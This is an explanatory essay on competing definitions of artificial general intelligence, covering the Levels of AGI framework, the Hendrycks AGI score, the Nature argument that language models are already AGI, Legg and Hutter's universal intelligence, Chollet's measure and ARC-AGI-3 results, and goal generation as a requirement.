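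This separation undermines the blogger's main piece of evidence, which is that the model did not ask for confirmation. That concerns how autonomously the model worked and does not raise its level on the AGI scale. Morris and colleagues also count knowing when to ask for help as a requirement for generality. A session in which the model never asked, and perhaps never needed to, cannot show whether it has that ability.

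In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the leading models "Competent" at short essays and simple coding but only "Emerging" at most tasks, including mathematics. The mathematics rating is clearly out of date. GPT-6 Astra's overall level is harder to determine, because that would require comparing it with skilled adults on an agreed list of tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. A different group had already turned a similar idea into a score.

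### A score out of 100

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and level of its cognitive abilities. They base their measure on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed through factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a standard version of the theory lists 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left out the physical and sensory ones, such as touch and smell, and used the rest to define ten domains, each worth 10 percent of the total score.

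| Domain | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a long document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Algebra, probability, calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, planning, inferring a rule | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Reordering a list just presented | 2% | 4% |
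| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Recognising and generating images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Recognising speech and rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reading, writing and reacting quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, but none of the gain came from memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. Both models scored zero on memory storage and got none of the four points for avoiding invented facts.

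Because the total is a simple sum, a high score can hide a complete absence of one ability. A system with full marks in nine domains and none in memory storage would score

$$9 \times 10\% + 0\% = 90\%$$

Hendrycks and colleagues give this example themselves, warning that such a system would have a form of "amnesia" that severely limited it, and they recommend publishing all ten scores with the total. The system would not count as AGI, because their threshold is 100 percent, but the total makes it look closer than it is. Another system that lacked only a sense of rhythm, which is worth 1 percent, would score 99 percent and also fail, although few people would care about the difference between it and AGI. Multiplying the domain scores instead of adding them would penalise a missing ability more heavily, but GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both score zero, so the measure would show no progress between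 them.

The threshold is also very high for a definition based on a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a score of 100 percent means mastering everything they test, which is more than a college degree requires. A well-educated adult who is deaf would lose marks on auditory processing, but nobody would conclude that they lacked general intelligence.

There appears to be no published score for a model later than GPT-5. In August 2026 the Hendrycks and colleagues website still showed only the original two scores, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, used scores from the same table. Current models would probably score higher in several domains, but it is less clear how they would do in memory storage. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 Astra can invent its own notation for an unfamiliar environment, but discards it afterwards and cannot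 build on it in later tasks.

The result would depend on whether tools count. Hendrycks and colleagues use "capability contortions" to mean using a strength to compensate for a weakness, such as putting a huge amount of text in the prompt because the model cannot store memories. In the document-task record, the new session of Claude that helped write the blog post had information about the handout only because the previous session had left a note. Under this framework, reading the note would be a workaround for missing long-term memory.

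An online critic objects that the distinction is arbitrary, because models also use their strength in language to make up for a weakness in logic when they write out their reasoning step by step, yet Hendrycks and colleagues do not treat this as a contortion. The objection is especially relevant to agents, since an agent consists of a model and a harness, and one function of the harness is to save notes. An employer who wants to know whether an agent can remember last week's instructions has little reason to care which part of it stores them. Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that the workarounds are expensive and break down over weeks of accumulated work. That is an empirical claim, and testing whole agents on work of that length would be a better check than ruling out notes in advance.

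*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses several definitions of AGI, finds similar gaps. An established theory fixes the list of abilities, so the definition's proposers cannot change the list to suit themselves. But they still have to decide how to adapt human tests to machines, how to weight the domains and what kinds of memory to allow. The definition also leaves out autonomous agency and does not specify whether performing well when prompted is enough to count as AGI.

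Even if a scorer treated the document task as complete proof of reading comprehension, writing ability and planning, it would earn only 7 percent (3, 3 and 1 respectively). Hendrycks and colleagues would not accept that score, because they do not regard solving an example as proof that a system has the ability.

### The argument in *Nature*

The standard in Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, is much easier to meet. The four authors, who work at the University of California San Diego in philosophy, linguistics and computer science, conclude that current language models are already AGI. Their argument, as quoted and summarised in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* and in an article by Johnson for their university, has five premises:

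1. Individual people have general intelligence. Some researchers deny that anything does, but Chen and colleagues set that view aside.
2. General intelligence means having enough breadth and depth of cognitive ability. There is no exact threshold, but there are clear cases: people have it and pocket calculators do not.
3. A machine should not have to meet requirements that people do not meet, such as never making mistakes or mastering every subject. It also does not need a body or a humanlike way of thinking.
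4. People judge each other's intelligence from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. The same kind of evidence should count for machines.
5. Language models behave in ways that show enough breadth and depth.

Proponents of this argument conclude that language models have general intelligence because it explains the models' behaviour better than the alternatives do, an inference to the best explanation. Whether intelligence also requires autonomy is a separate dispute.

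Chen and colleagues support the fifth premise with three levels of evidence, and they consider the first two met. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation. In March 2025, other researchers at their university found that judges trying to tell a machine from a person in text conversations (a Turing test) took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time. The second level is expert performance, such as gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they do not require because hardly any people achieve it.

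Claude Opus 4.5 was one of the leading models when the article appeared, so by this standard it was probably already AGI when it made the handout. But it would qualify because of its results in mathematics, science and other fields. Chen and colleagues write that "no single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates", and one handout adds very little. Under this definition, the blogger could therefore have been right about the model, but for a poor reason.

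### Is behaviour enough?

Several critics reject the fourth premise. In a comment on the Daily Nous post, the philosopher Tim Maudlin points out that a large enough look-up table, with a stored answer for every possible input, could pass any test conducted by keyboard without being at all intelligent. He accepts that behaviour can be evidence of intelligence, but thinks its origin matters too. A shopper can normally recognise fruit at a glance, but should be more careful after learning that many people are making convincing imitations. Similarly, knowing that engineers built a system to produce humanlike text should change what an observer concludes from the text.

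Chen and colleagues can agree that behaviour is only evidence of intelligence, and then rule out the look-up table because of its size. Maudlin acknowledges that it would have to be larger than the visible universe, so no actual language model can work that way. He replies that language models prove an unintelligent system can be much smaller, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. The example does show that a system could, in principle, behave intelligently without being intelligent. This is a problem for a definition that is supposed to capture intelligence, but not for the definition in OpenAI's Charter, which a look-up table would meet if it could operate autonomously and outperform people at most paid work.

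Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, objects to treating people and language models as comparable black boxes. Nobody fully understands how human minds produce behaviour, and intelligence is the only available explanation for it. Engineers designed language models, however, and know that they work by statistical optimisation of token prediction (repeatedly predicting the next piece of text). Vannacci thinks this is enough to explain what they do. On this view, establishing AGI would require behaviour that the known mechanism cannot fully explain.

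The difference Vannacci describes is real, but the conclusion does not follow from it. Knowing that a model predicts text does not explain how it solves a difficult new problem that an earlier model, trained on the same principle, got wrong. Leon Bergen, one of the *Nature* authors, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems. Even a complete explanation of the mechanism would not rule out intelligence. If neuroscientists one day explained every human thought in terms of brain cells, people would still be intelligent. Also, no machine that its builders fully understood could meet Vannacci's requirement, however capable it was.

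Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, argues that behaving as if one knows something is different from knowing it. A model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law, but concluding that it does know the law is a further inference. Salvaggio also considers the tests circular, because developers design language models to produce the signs that people associate with thought and then use those signs as evidence of intelligence.

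Chen and colleagues can reply that their claim is about abilities, not inner experience. Salvaggio partly accepts this for tasks with a clear result, since a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. Making the PDF had a clear result because the file either opens or does not. The circularity is a more serious concern when developers train a model on the kind of test that others later use to assess it. Performance on tasks that developers did not anticipate would be better evidence.

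Salvaggio also argues that current models do not even behave as if they know the law in some of the ways that matter in practice, such as valuing truth. A defence based on abilities does not address this point. If Salvaggio is right, the models lack some of the depth that Chen and colleagues require.

### Do benchmarks show breadth?

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, disputes the fifth premise, arguing that benchmark success does not imply general intelligence. Benchmarks test specific skills under controlled conditions, and developers can train models on the tests or on very similar material. The essay cites medical research in which models gave correct answers even when key information was missing, but became unreliable after small changes to the questions. It also cites a study of news sources in which models often reached the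 same ratings as people, but gave confident verdicts when people withheld judgment because the evidence was weak.

Chen and colleagues argue from accumulating evidence, so they do not need benchmarks to entail their conclusion. But the medical findings are also evidence about behaviour, and they count against depth. If a small change to a question can make a model fail, the model's original score overstated what it could do. Hendrycks and colleagues, including Marcus, recommend rewording test questions for this reason.

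The essay also relies on economic evidence, including an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. This is weaker support because companies can be slow to adopt a useful technology. Chen and colleagues also argue that profitability is a possible result of general intelligence, not part of what it is. Low returns would be more relevant to the Charter definition, but they could still reflect slow adoption.

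Some of the essay's claims about mathematics are outdated. Quattrociocchi and colleagues attributed AI proofs of open problems mainly to fast searching and recombining of existing techniques, and said that models struggled with long-horizon reasoning. GPT-6 Astra has since come close to full marks on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and produced proofs that a computer can check. But it scored 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which supports their more general point that excellent results in one area are a poor guide to performance in another.

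Chen and colleagues respond to concerns about invented facts by noting that people also have false memories and cognitive biases. A commenter on Daily Nous answers that a philosophy professor can usually say roughly where their knowledge ends, while language models are much less predictable about this. The study of news sources also suggests this. A person who makes mistakes but knows when to be doubtful can ask for help, and Morris and colleagues would test a system for this ability.

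Another commenter, Daniel Story, notices that the definition seems to change during the argument. Chen and colleagues begin with the common idea that AGI can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Later they dismiss the demand for a body as a bias towards humans, even though their starting definition was based on humans. They could reply that controlling a body is not a cognitive task, but that would not resolve the larger difference between "almost all" human cognitive tasks and "sufficient" breadth and depth. Expert results in several fields are good evidence of sufficient breadth and depth, but much weaker evidence that a system can do almost all human cognitive tasks. Their conclusion is plausible if "sufficient" is the standard, but they have not established it for "almost all".

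### How many tasks would be enough

All four definitions concern a range of tasks, and a single success provides very little information about a range. Suppose that researchers agreed on a list of tasks and chose $n$ of them at random, and that the model succeeded at every one. If the model could do only a share $r$ of the list, the probability of this result would be about $r^n$. Five successes would be enough to reject, at the usual 5 percent level, the hypothesis that the model can do half the list or less, since $0.5^5 \approx 0.03$. Rejecting a share of 90 percent or less would take 29 successes.

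The document task does not support even this weak conclusion, because the blogger did not choose it at random. Writing, layout, file conversion and error recovery also do not count as four separate successes, because a model trained to produce documents with tools would probably manage all of them together.

A proper test would also have to compare the model with people. To test the Charter's definition, the list of tasks would need to represent paid work, with more weight on work of greater economic value. To test the definition in Levels of AGI, it would need to include learning new skills and recognising when to ask for help. Running 29 tasks would be fairly easy, but agreeing on the list would be harder, and Morris and colleagues left it open.

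## AGI defined by learning and reaching goals in new environments

A test of breadth needs a list of tasks, and people can always dispute the list. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to avoid this by including every environment that a computer could simulate. Shane Legg had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" a few years earlier, and he and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to people, dogs and machines. They took the idea that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ..." from existing expert definitions and turned it into a formula.

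### Universal intelligence

In the formula, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number indicating how well the agent is doing. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is always to guess one. If they are heavily biased, an intelligent agent should notice this after some rounds and change its guess.

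An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in every environment, added up with a weight for each:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is its universal intelligence.
- $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and $\mu$ is one of them.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment $\mu$.
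- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

Suppose one environment has a complexity of 3 and another a complexity of 10. Their weights are $2^{-3} = 1/8$ and $2^{-10} = 1/1024$. An agent that can expect a reward of 0.5 in the simple environment and the full 1 in the complex one gets, from the two together,

$$0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{8} + 1 \times \tfrac{1}{1024} \approx 0.063$$

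An agent with an expected value of 0.6 in the simple environment and 0 in the complex one scores 0.075. This is the higher score, even though the agent fails completely in the complex environment.

Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula also fits and gives 58. Giving simple environments more weight rewards agents that reason this way. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection is serious because different weights could put a different agent first. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the programming language can also change the ranking, because a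 program's length depends partly on the language it is written in.

The measure captures the difference between narrow and general systems. Deep Blue scores lower than a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards, because it can only play chess, while the basic program can learn something in many environments.

The environment supplies the reward and therefore the goal. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment it might be in and always takes the action with the greatest expected reward. AIXI has no goals of its own beyond collecting reward, so whether it plays chess or guesses coin tosses depends on what the environment rewards. An agent that generated its own goals and pursued them at the expense of reward would score lower. Legg and Hutter accept that people are different, because their rewards and punishments,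 such as the pain of touching something hot, arise inside them. But they point out that an agent with complete control over its reward could always give itself the maximum, which would make the score meaningless.

Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly, because there are infinitely many environments and no program can work out the Kolmogorov complexity of every one. Showing that a program is the shortest that produces some result requires knowing whether each shorter program will eventually produce it or run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can decide this. Legg and Hutter therefore describe their formula as a definition, not a test. They suggest running an agent in a large sample of environments and replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that also counts running time. Legg and Veness's *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*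 (2011) took up the problem of building a practical test. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also proposed the Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, which AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) describes as using automatically generated environments and allowing for agents that work at different speeds.

### Efficiency in acquiring skills

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that a measure of intelligence has to specify a range of tasks, and recommends the tasks that matter to people. Chollet rejects a single scale for all possible intelligence because he thinks human minds, like human bodies, are general only within limits. Human bodies can climb Everest and play basketball but are unfit for most of the universe. Similarly, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map but bad at finding the longest one.

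Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how much the new situations differ from those it has practised on. High skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with built-in knowledge or unlimited practice. For example, if two people with the same background practise an unfamiliar game for an hour, the one who ends up playing better has learned more efficiently. That conclusion wouldn't follow if one of them had already been practising for a year.

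Chollet expresses prior knowledge as the share of a solution that the system already contains when training begins:

$$P = \frac{H(\mathrm{Sol}) - H(\mathrm{Sol} \mid \mathrm{IS}_0)}{H(\mathrm{Sol})}$$

$H(\mathrm{Sol})$ is the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough, and $H(\mathrm{Sol} \mid \mathrm{IS}_0)$ is the length still needed when starting from the untrained system, $\mathrm{IS}_0$. If the program takes 1,000 bits from scratch but only 200 when starting from the system, then $P = (1000 - 200)/1000 = 0.8$, meaning the system had 80 percent of the information it needed before training.

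A similar ratio measures generalisation difficulty, or how much of the solution is missing from the shortest program that performs perfectly in training. In one of Chollet's examples, the training data are points on a line, with −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The rule "true if greater than zero" fits both points but mislabels a new point at −0.1, which is true. A program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. This program is longer but generalises better. Both ratios use Kolmogorov complexity, which Chollet writes as $H$, so neither can be computed exactly.

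Legg and Hutter had already objected to including efficiency in a definition of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because it had a smaller brain. Their argument concerns computing resources, however, while Chollet is concerned with knowledge and practice. Legg and Hutter's own measure also favours agents that learn quickly from data, since slow learners collect less reward. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts more generally that the everyday notion of intelligence can be reduced to efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence.

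*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* describes Google DeepMind's levels of AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score and Chollet's measure of learning efficiency as "three quantities" rather than three estimates of the same quantity. A system could therefore do well on the first two after enormous amounts of training and still be a poor learner by Chollet's standard.

Chollet's definition doesn't require goal generation either. The task includes a scoring function that determines what counts as doing well. In his formal model, Chollet assumes the system is trying to become good at the task and does "not attempt to model why".

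### A test without instructions

Chollet and Mike Knoop co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Its third benchmark, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of unfamiliar video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or, in some games, select a square. No text explains what the keys do, what the coloured shapes are or how to win. The games also avoid numbers, letters and pictures of recognisable objects such as door keys. Each game's first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned.

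Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. The foundation's claim that humans can solve all the games is based on this threshold, so it does not mean that a typical person can.

To complete a level efficiently, a player must explore, work out the rules and carry out a plan without wasting moves. If a capable human takes $h$ actions and the AI takes $a$, the AI's score for the level is

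$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 percent. The limit of 1.15 prevents one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. Later levels count for more, and an AI must finish a game to get full marks for it.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of the leading language models, at 0.50 percent. In July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.2 percent for that model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* later reported that Astra, the model that prompted the AGI declarations of September, scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning state between moves. In a run with the adapter that scored 98.6 percent overall, Astra used fewer actions than the median human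 on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. The median covers only people who completed the level.

Once a leading model has worked out a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had instead expected AI systems to keep needing many more actions than people, even once they could finish the games.

Newer models have perfect or nearly perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100 percent for GPT-6.2, 99.09 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, all from November 2026 and probably obtained with adapters. Smaller models score much lower. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 2.55 percent, although it scored 96.5 percent on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-1.

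These results are strong evidence that the best models can learn the rules of unfamiliar games from very little experience. They are less conclusive about efficiency in Chollet's full sense, because the score does not account for what a model learned before the test. A developer could train a model on thousands of similar games so that it needs fewer actions in a new one. ARC Prize tries to limit this by keeping its test games private and making them different from the public ones. It believes that leading models had already learned the format of the two earlier benchmarks, whether or not their developers intended this. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's usual code for matching numbers to colours, although the prompt had not mentioned it.

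The score also doesn't measure how much computation a model uses. Astra's 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that test set. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per attempted game, before bonuses. Astra therefore used moves more efficiently than people did, but cost much more per game.

### The model or the model with its harness

The same model did very differently in the two harnesses, as some of ARC Prize's results for Astra show:

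| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapter |
|---|---:|---:|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The adapter also preserves the private reasoning behind those notes, and it summarises the history when it is too long to fit.

OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found that the harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move and dropped the oldest moves when the history grew too long, so the model kept having to work out the game again. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would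 have scored 48 percent on the same games.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings makes comparisons fair. ARC Prize also had evidence that a harness can hide a model's weaknesses. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero without a harness and 97.1 percent with one that researchers at Duke University had developed using a few of the public games. In another game, it scored zero with or without the harness. The harness supplied a strategy that suited some games, so the high score partly reflected its designers' work.

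That objection is weaker against the adapter, which contains no strategy for these games. OpenAI uses the same two settings in its own products. Human players also remember what they were thinking one move ago, so the adapter in some ways brings an agent closer to their situation. The adapter seems fair for deciding whether an agent can learn a new game, but the standard harness is more useful for comparing models under the same conditions.

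TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning in the adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the standard harness by 34 points. It also criticises the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, because the two scores came from different harnesses. The correction is fair, but the headline goes too far. Astra needed the adapter to get close to full marks, but the adapter alone would not have been enough. In the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent and Astra scored 62.7 percent. With settings very similar to the adapter's, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3 percent, on easier games than Astra played.

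The way a task is presented can also matter. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) treats an ARC-AGI-3 game as a different environment when its description changes or its images are removed, even if the underlying game is the same. A score therefore applies to a particular combination of model, harness and task presentation.

ARC Prize now reports results for both harnesses and doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. It thinks an AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, but it warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not be proof of AGI. All the games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most of what people learn to do. Legg and Hutter compared the problem to testing whether a sequence is random. A sequence can pass every available test and still contain a pattern that the tests missed, which is a reason to find better tests rather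 than change the definition.

### Finding a goal and setting one

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can infer a goal rather than generate its own, although ARC Prize lists "goal-setting" among the abilities tested and its paper refers to the agent's "own intrinsic drive". The designers of each game have already decided what counts as winning, and the agent has to find out what that is. The prompt published with the benchmark even includes the sentence "Your goal is to win."

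Suppose an agent ignored the winning condition and spent its moves arranging the coloured squares into a symmetrical pattern. If nothing in the prompt or the game had suggested this, it might be goal generation, but the agent would score zero. Designers can score goal inference because it has a correct answer, but a benchmark that counts completed levels cannot detect goal generation, which has none.

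Inferring a goal is demanding, and it is a separate ability from carrying out a plan. Legg and Hutter noticed the same difficulty in animal experiments. Researchers cannot explain a task to a rat, so they reward it for doing the right thing. A rat that fails may have been unable to do the task or may never have discovered what the task was. An agent that fails an ARC-AGI-3 level may have failed for either reason. When an agent succeeds, it must usually have found both the goal and a way to reach it, because the designers checked that random play would almost never complete a level.

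The January document task required much less goal inference, since the user had asked for a handout and said whom it was for. The model's switch to another PDF program after an error is slight evidence that it could adapt. The switch does not measure learning efficiency, because nobody recorded how many attempts a person would have needed, and nobody knows how many similar errors were in the model's training data. There were probably many, since converting files is a common programming task. A better test would use an invented file converter with unfamiliar rules and no manual, and compare how many attempts the model and first-time human users needed.

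The task counts for even less under Legg and Hutter's definition, which gives less weight to environments that take longer programs to describe. A program describing this environment, including the blogger's articles, the converters and their errors, would be at least thousands of bits long. Even at 1,000 bits, the environment's weight would be $2^{-1000}$, so perfect performance would add almost nothing to the model's universal intelligence. The same is true of nearly any office job, which makes the measure a poor guide to whether a system can do useful work.

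### Internals or capabilities

Goertzel's early description of AGI also requires self-understanding and autonomous self-control, unlike either of these definitions. In 2006 he gave a shorter definition of intelligence, "Achieving complex goals in complex environments", which omits both requirements. Legg and Hutter quote it and presume that Goertzel did not see it as seriously incompatible with theirs.

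Both extra requirements are imprecise. "Autonomous self-control" could mean keeping to a plan and correcting mistakes without help. Astra did this in the games, using notes to keep track of rules and unfinished plans. The term could also mean deciding what to pursue, which the games do not test. Self-understanding might include knowing what one can and cannot do, and researchers could test this by asking a model to predict which levels it would complete. If Goertzel meant inner awareness, a game score would not be enough to establish it.

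Legg and Hutter care about understanding, creativity or consciousness only if it makes a measurable difference to performance. The philosopher Ned Block argued that a machine could pass a Turing test using only an enormous look-up table. Legg and Hutter reply that if such a machine did well in a wide enough range of environments, they would not care how it worked. Other researchers disagree. Legg and Hutter cite R. R. Gudwin, who thinks a test of intelligence should examine a system's architecture as well as its behaviour.

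An online forum post, *Real AGI*, also defines AGI by what a system has inside it. The name is partly an acronym for "Reasoning, Reflective Entities with Autonomy and Learning". The system must be able to think about its own thinking, act without close direction and keep learning from experience. Autonomy here includes having explicit goals and setting new subgoals, but the post does not require the system to choose its final goals. In the comments, the author says that language models already choose subgoals, though not well enough.

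Learning is a harder requirement for agents built on language models. The post distinguished at least four kinds of continuous learning in people: holding information in mind, remembering particular events, gradually absorbing knowledge and habits, and learning from reward. It estimated that these agents had "one and a fraction" of them. Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3 doesn't change this estimate much, because the model itself didn't change between the first level and the last. Everything it learned about a game was in the text and reasoning state that the harness carried forward.

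One commenter liked the definition but advised against attaching it to the term AGI, which already had too many definitions. The commenter preferred the approach of Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk and had switched to the term "transformative AI", which refers to AI's effects on the world. Others doubted that engineers could easily combine the required abilities, and one wrote that agency "is not sequence prediction + a few hacks".

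The post argues that fully general intelligence would imply all these abilities. For example, a system that can think about anything can think about itself, and one that can master new subjects must be able to learn. But if that is right, the definition doesn't need to include these abilities, because a broad enough test of capabilities would reveal when one was missing. If it is wrong, a system could do everything people can do without having all of them, and there would have to be another reason to deny that the system was AGI.

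A longer test could help settle whether saved notes are enough for an agent to learn or whether the model itself has to change. Researchers could give an agent a new game every day for a year, with later games building on skills from much earlier ones. Tests like this could not show whether AGI requires goal generation, because people would still supply the games and decide what counted as winning.

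## Goal generation as a requirement for AGI

The blogger behind the document task gave no argument for requiring goal generation or value updates, but others have argued for similar requirements. Whether they are right depends on what "setting a goal" means, and it can mean at least four things.

### Four meanings of "setting a goal"

A robot that works in a family's home could set a goal in any of these ways:

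| Meaning | What the robot starts with | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a subgoal | The instruction "make tea" | Filling the kettle |
| Inferring a goal | The sight of someone with wet hands looking around | The conclusion that they want a towel |
| Inventing a task that serves a given value | A standing preference for people's safety | Moving a cup away from the edge of a table |
| Adopting a new final goal | Whatever goals and values it had before | Studying birds for its own sake |

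A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, as Häggström (2021) explains in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues as a means to a final goal.

Choosing subgoals is too common to be a sign of AGI, since language models were already doing it in 2022. In *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026) treat forming goals as an ability beyond this. They find that existing methods mostly discover subgoals, usually within one domain, and that the systems lack the "intrinsic drives" behind open-ended exploration. The ARC-AGI-3 games show that inferring a goal can be harder than choosing subgoals, but someone else still set the goal. The document task involved only choosing subgoals and inferring a goal.

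If AGI requires goal generation, that must mean inventing tasks or adopting new final goals. These demands are very different, since a robot could invent hundreds of household tasks a day without ever questioning the values behind them.

The distinction between inventing a task and choosing a subgoal also sometimes depends only on whether the robot received its value as an instruction or through training. If the family had told the robot to keep the house safe, moving the cup would be a subgoal. If its developers had trained it to prefer safety, the same movement would be a task it invented. The robot can finish an instruction like "make tea" but can't finish preferring safety. However, the instruction "keep the house safe" is just as open-ended as the preference.

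### The Tong test

The fullest published case for requiring self-set tasks comes from the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Peng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *The Tong Test*, propose testing AGI in simulated rooms where an agent with a virtual body deals with objects and people. "Tong" is the pronunciation of the Chinese character for "general". They want the test to look for five features:

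- The system can perform infinitely many tasks.
- It generates tasks for itself, without detailed instructions.
- Its values align with human values.
- It understands physical and social causes.
- It has a body, physical or virtual, through which it takes part in human life.

For the first feature, Peng and colleagues ask how many tasks a system must be able to do to count as general. They argue that if $N$ tasks are not enough, then $N + 1$ are not enough either, so no finite number will do. The same reasoning would prove that no number of grains makes a heap of sand. Requiring infinitely many tasks doesn't help much either, since a calculator with unlimited memory could do infinitely many different additions. The variety of the tasks matters more than their number. Peng and colleagues accept that nobody can run an infinite test and suggest sampling combinations of abilities and values,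 which is close to how one would test a definition of AGI based on performance.

The argument works better as a warning about task lists, because any list drawn up in advance will leave something out. Peng and colleagues imagine a household robot that comes across a crying baby, a situation nobody trained it for. They also ask whether it would throw away a hundred-dollar bill lying on the floor, and whether it would obey a small child who asked for sharp scissors. The robot would need initiative to respond to the baby, but in the scissors case it would need to refuse a goal that somebody gave it.

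In their account, self-set tasks come from values by way of causes. A hungry monkey values food, and so it acquires the task of getting some bananas. It can't jump two metres to reach them, because gravity limits what its muscles can do. Climbing the tree would work, so it climbs. Peng and colleagues call this the "value-causality-behavior chain". They describe a task as a pair of sets of situations, where it starts and where it should end:

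$$T = (\phi_{\text{initial}}, \phi_{\text{target}}), \qquad \phi = \{\, s \mid f_i(s) = t_i,\ i = 1, \ldots, k \,\}$$

Here $s$ is a state of the environment, each $f_i$ measures one of $k$ features of that state, and $t_i$ is the required value of that feature. For the cup, a single feature could be whether it is within ten centimetres of the table's edge, which is true in every state in $\phi_{\text{initial}}$ and false in every state in $\phi_{\text{target}}$.

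This notation also separates the four meanings of setting a goal. A system that chooses subgoals adds situations between the start and the target. One that infers a goal works out a $\phi_{\text{target}}$ that someone else has set. One that invents a task picks $\phi_{\text{target}}$ itself, using value functions that rank situations as better or worse. One that adopts a new final goal changes which situations it ranks highly.

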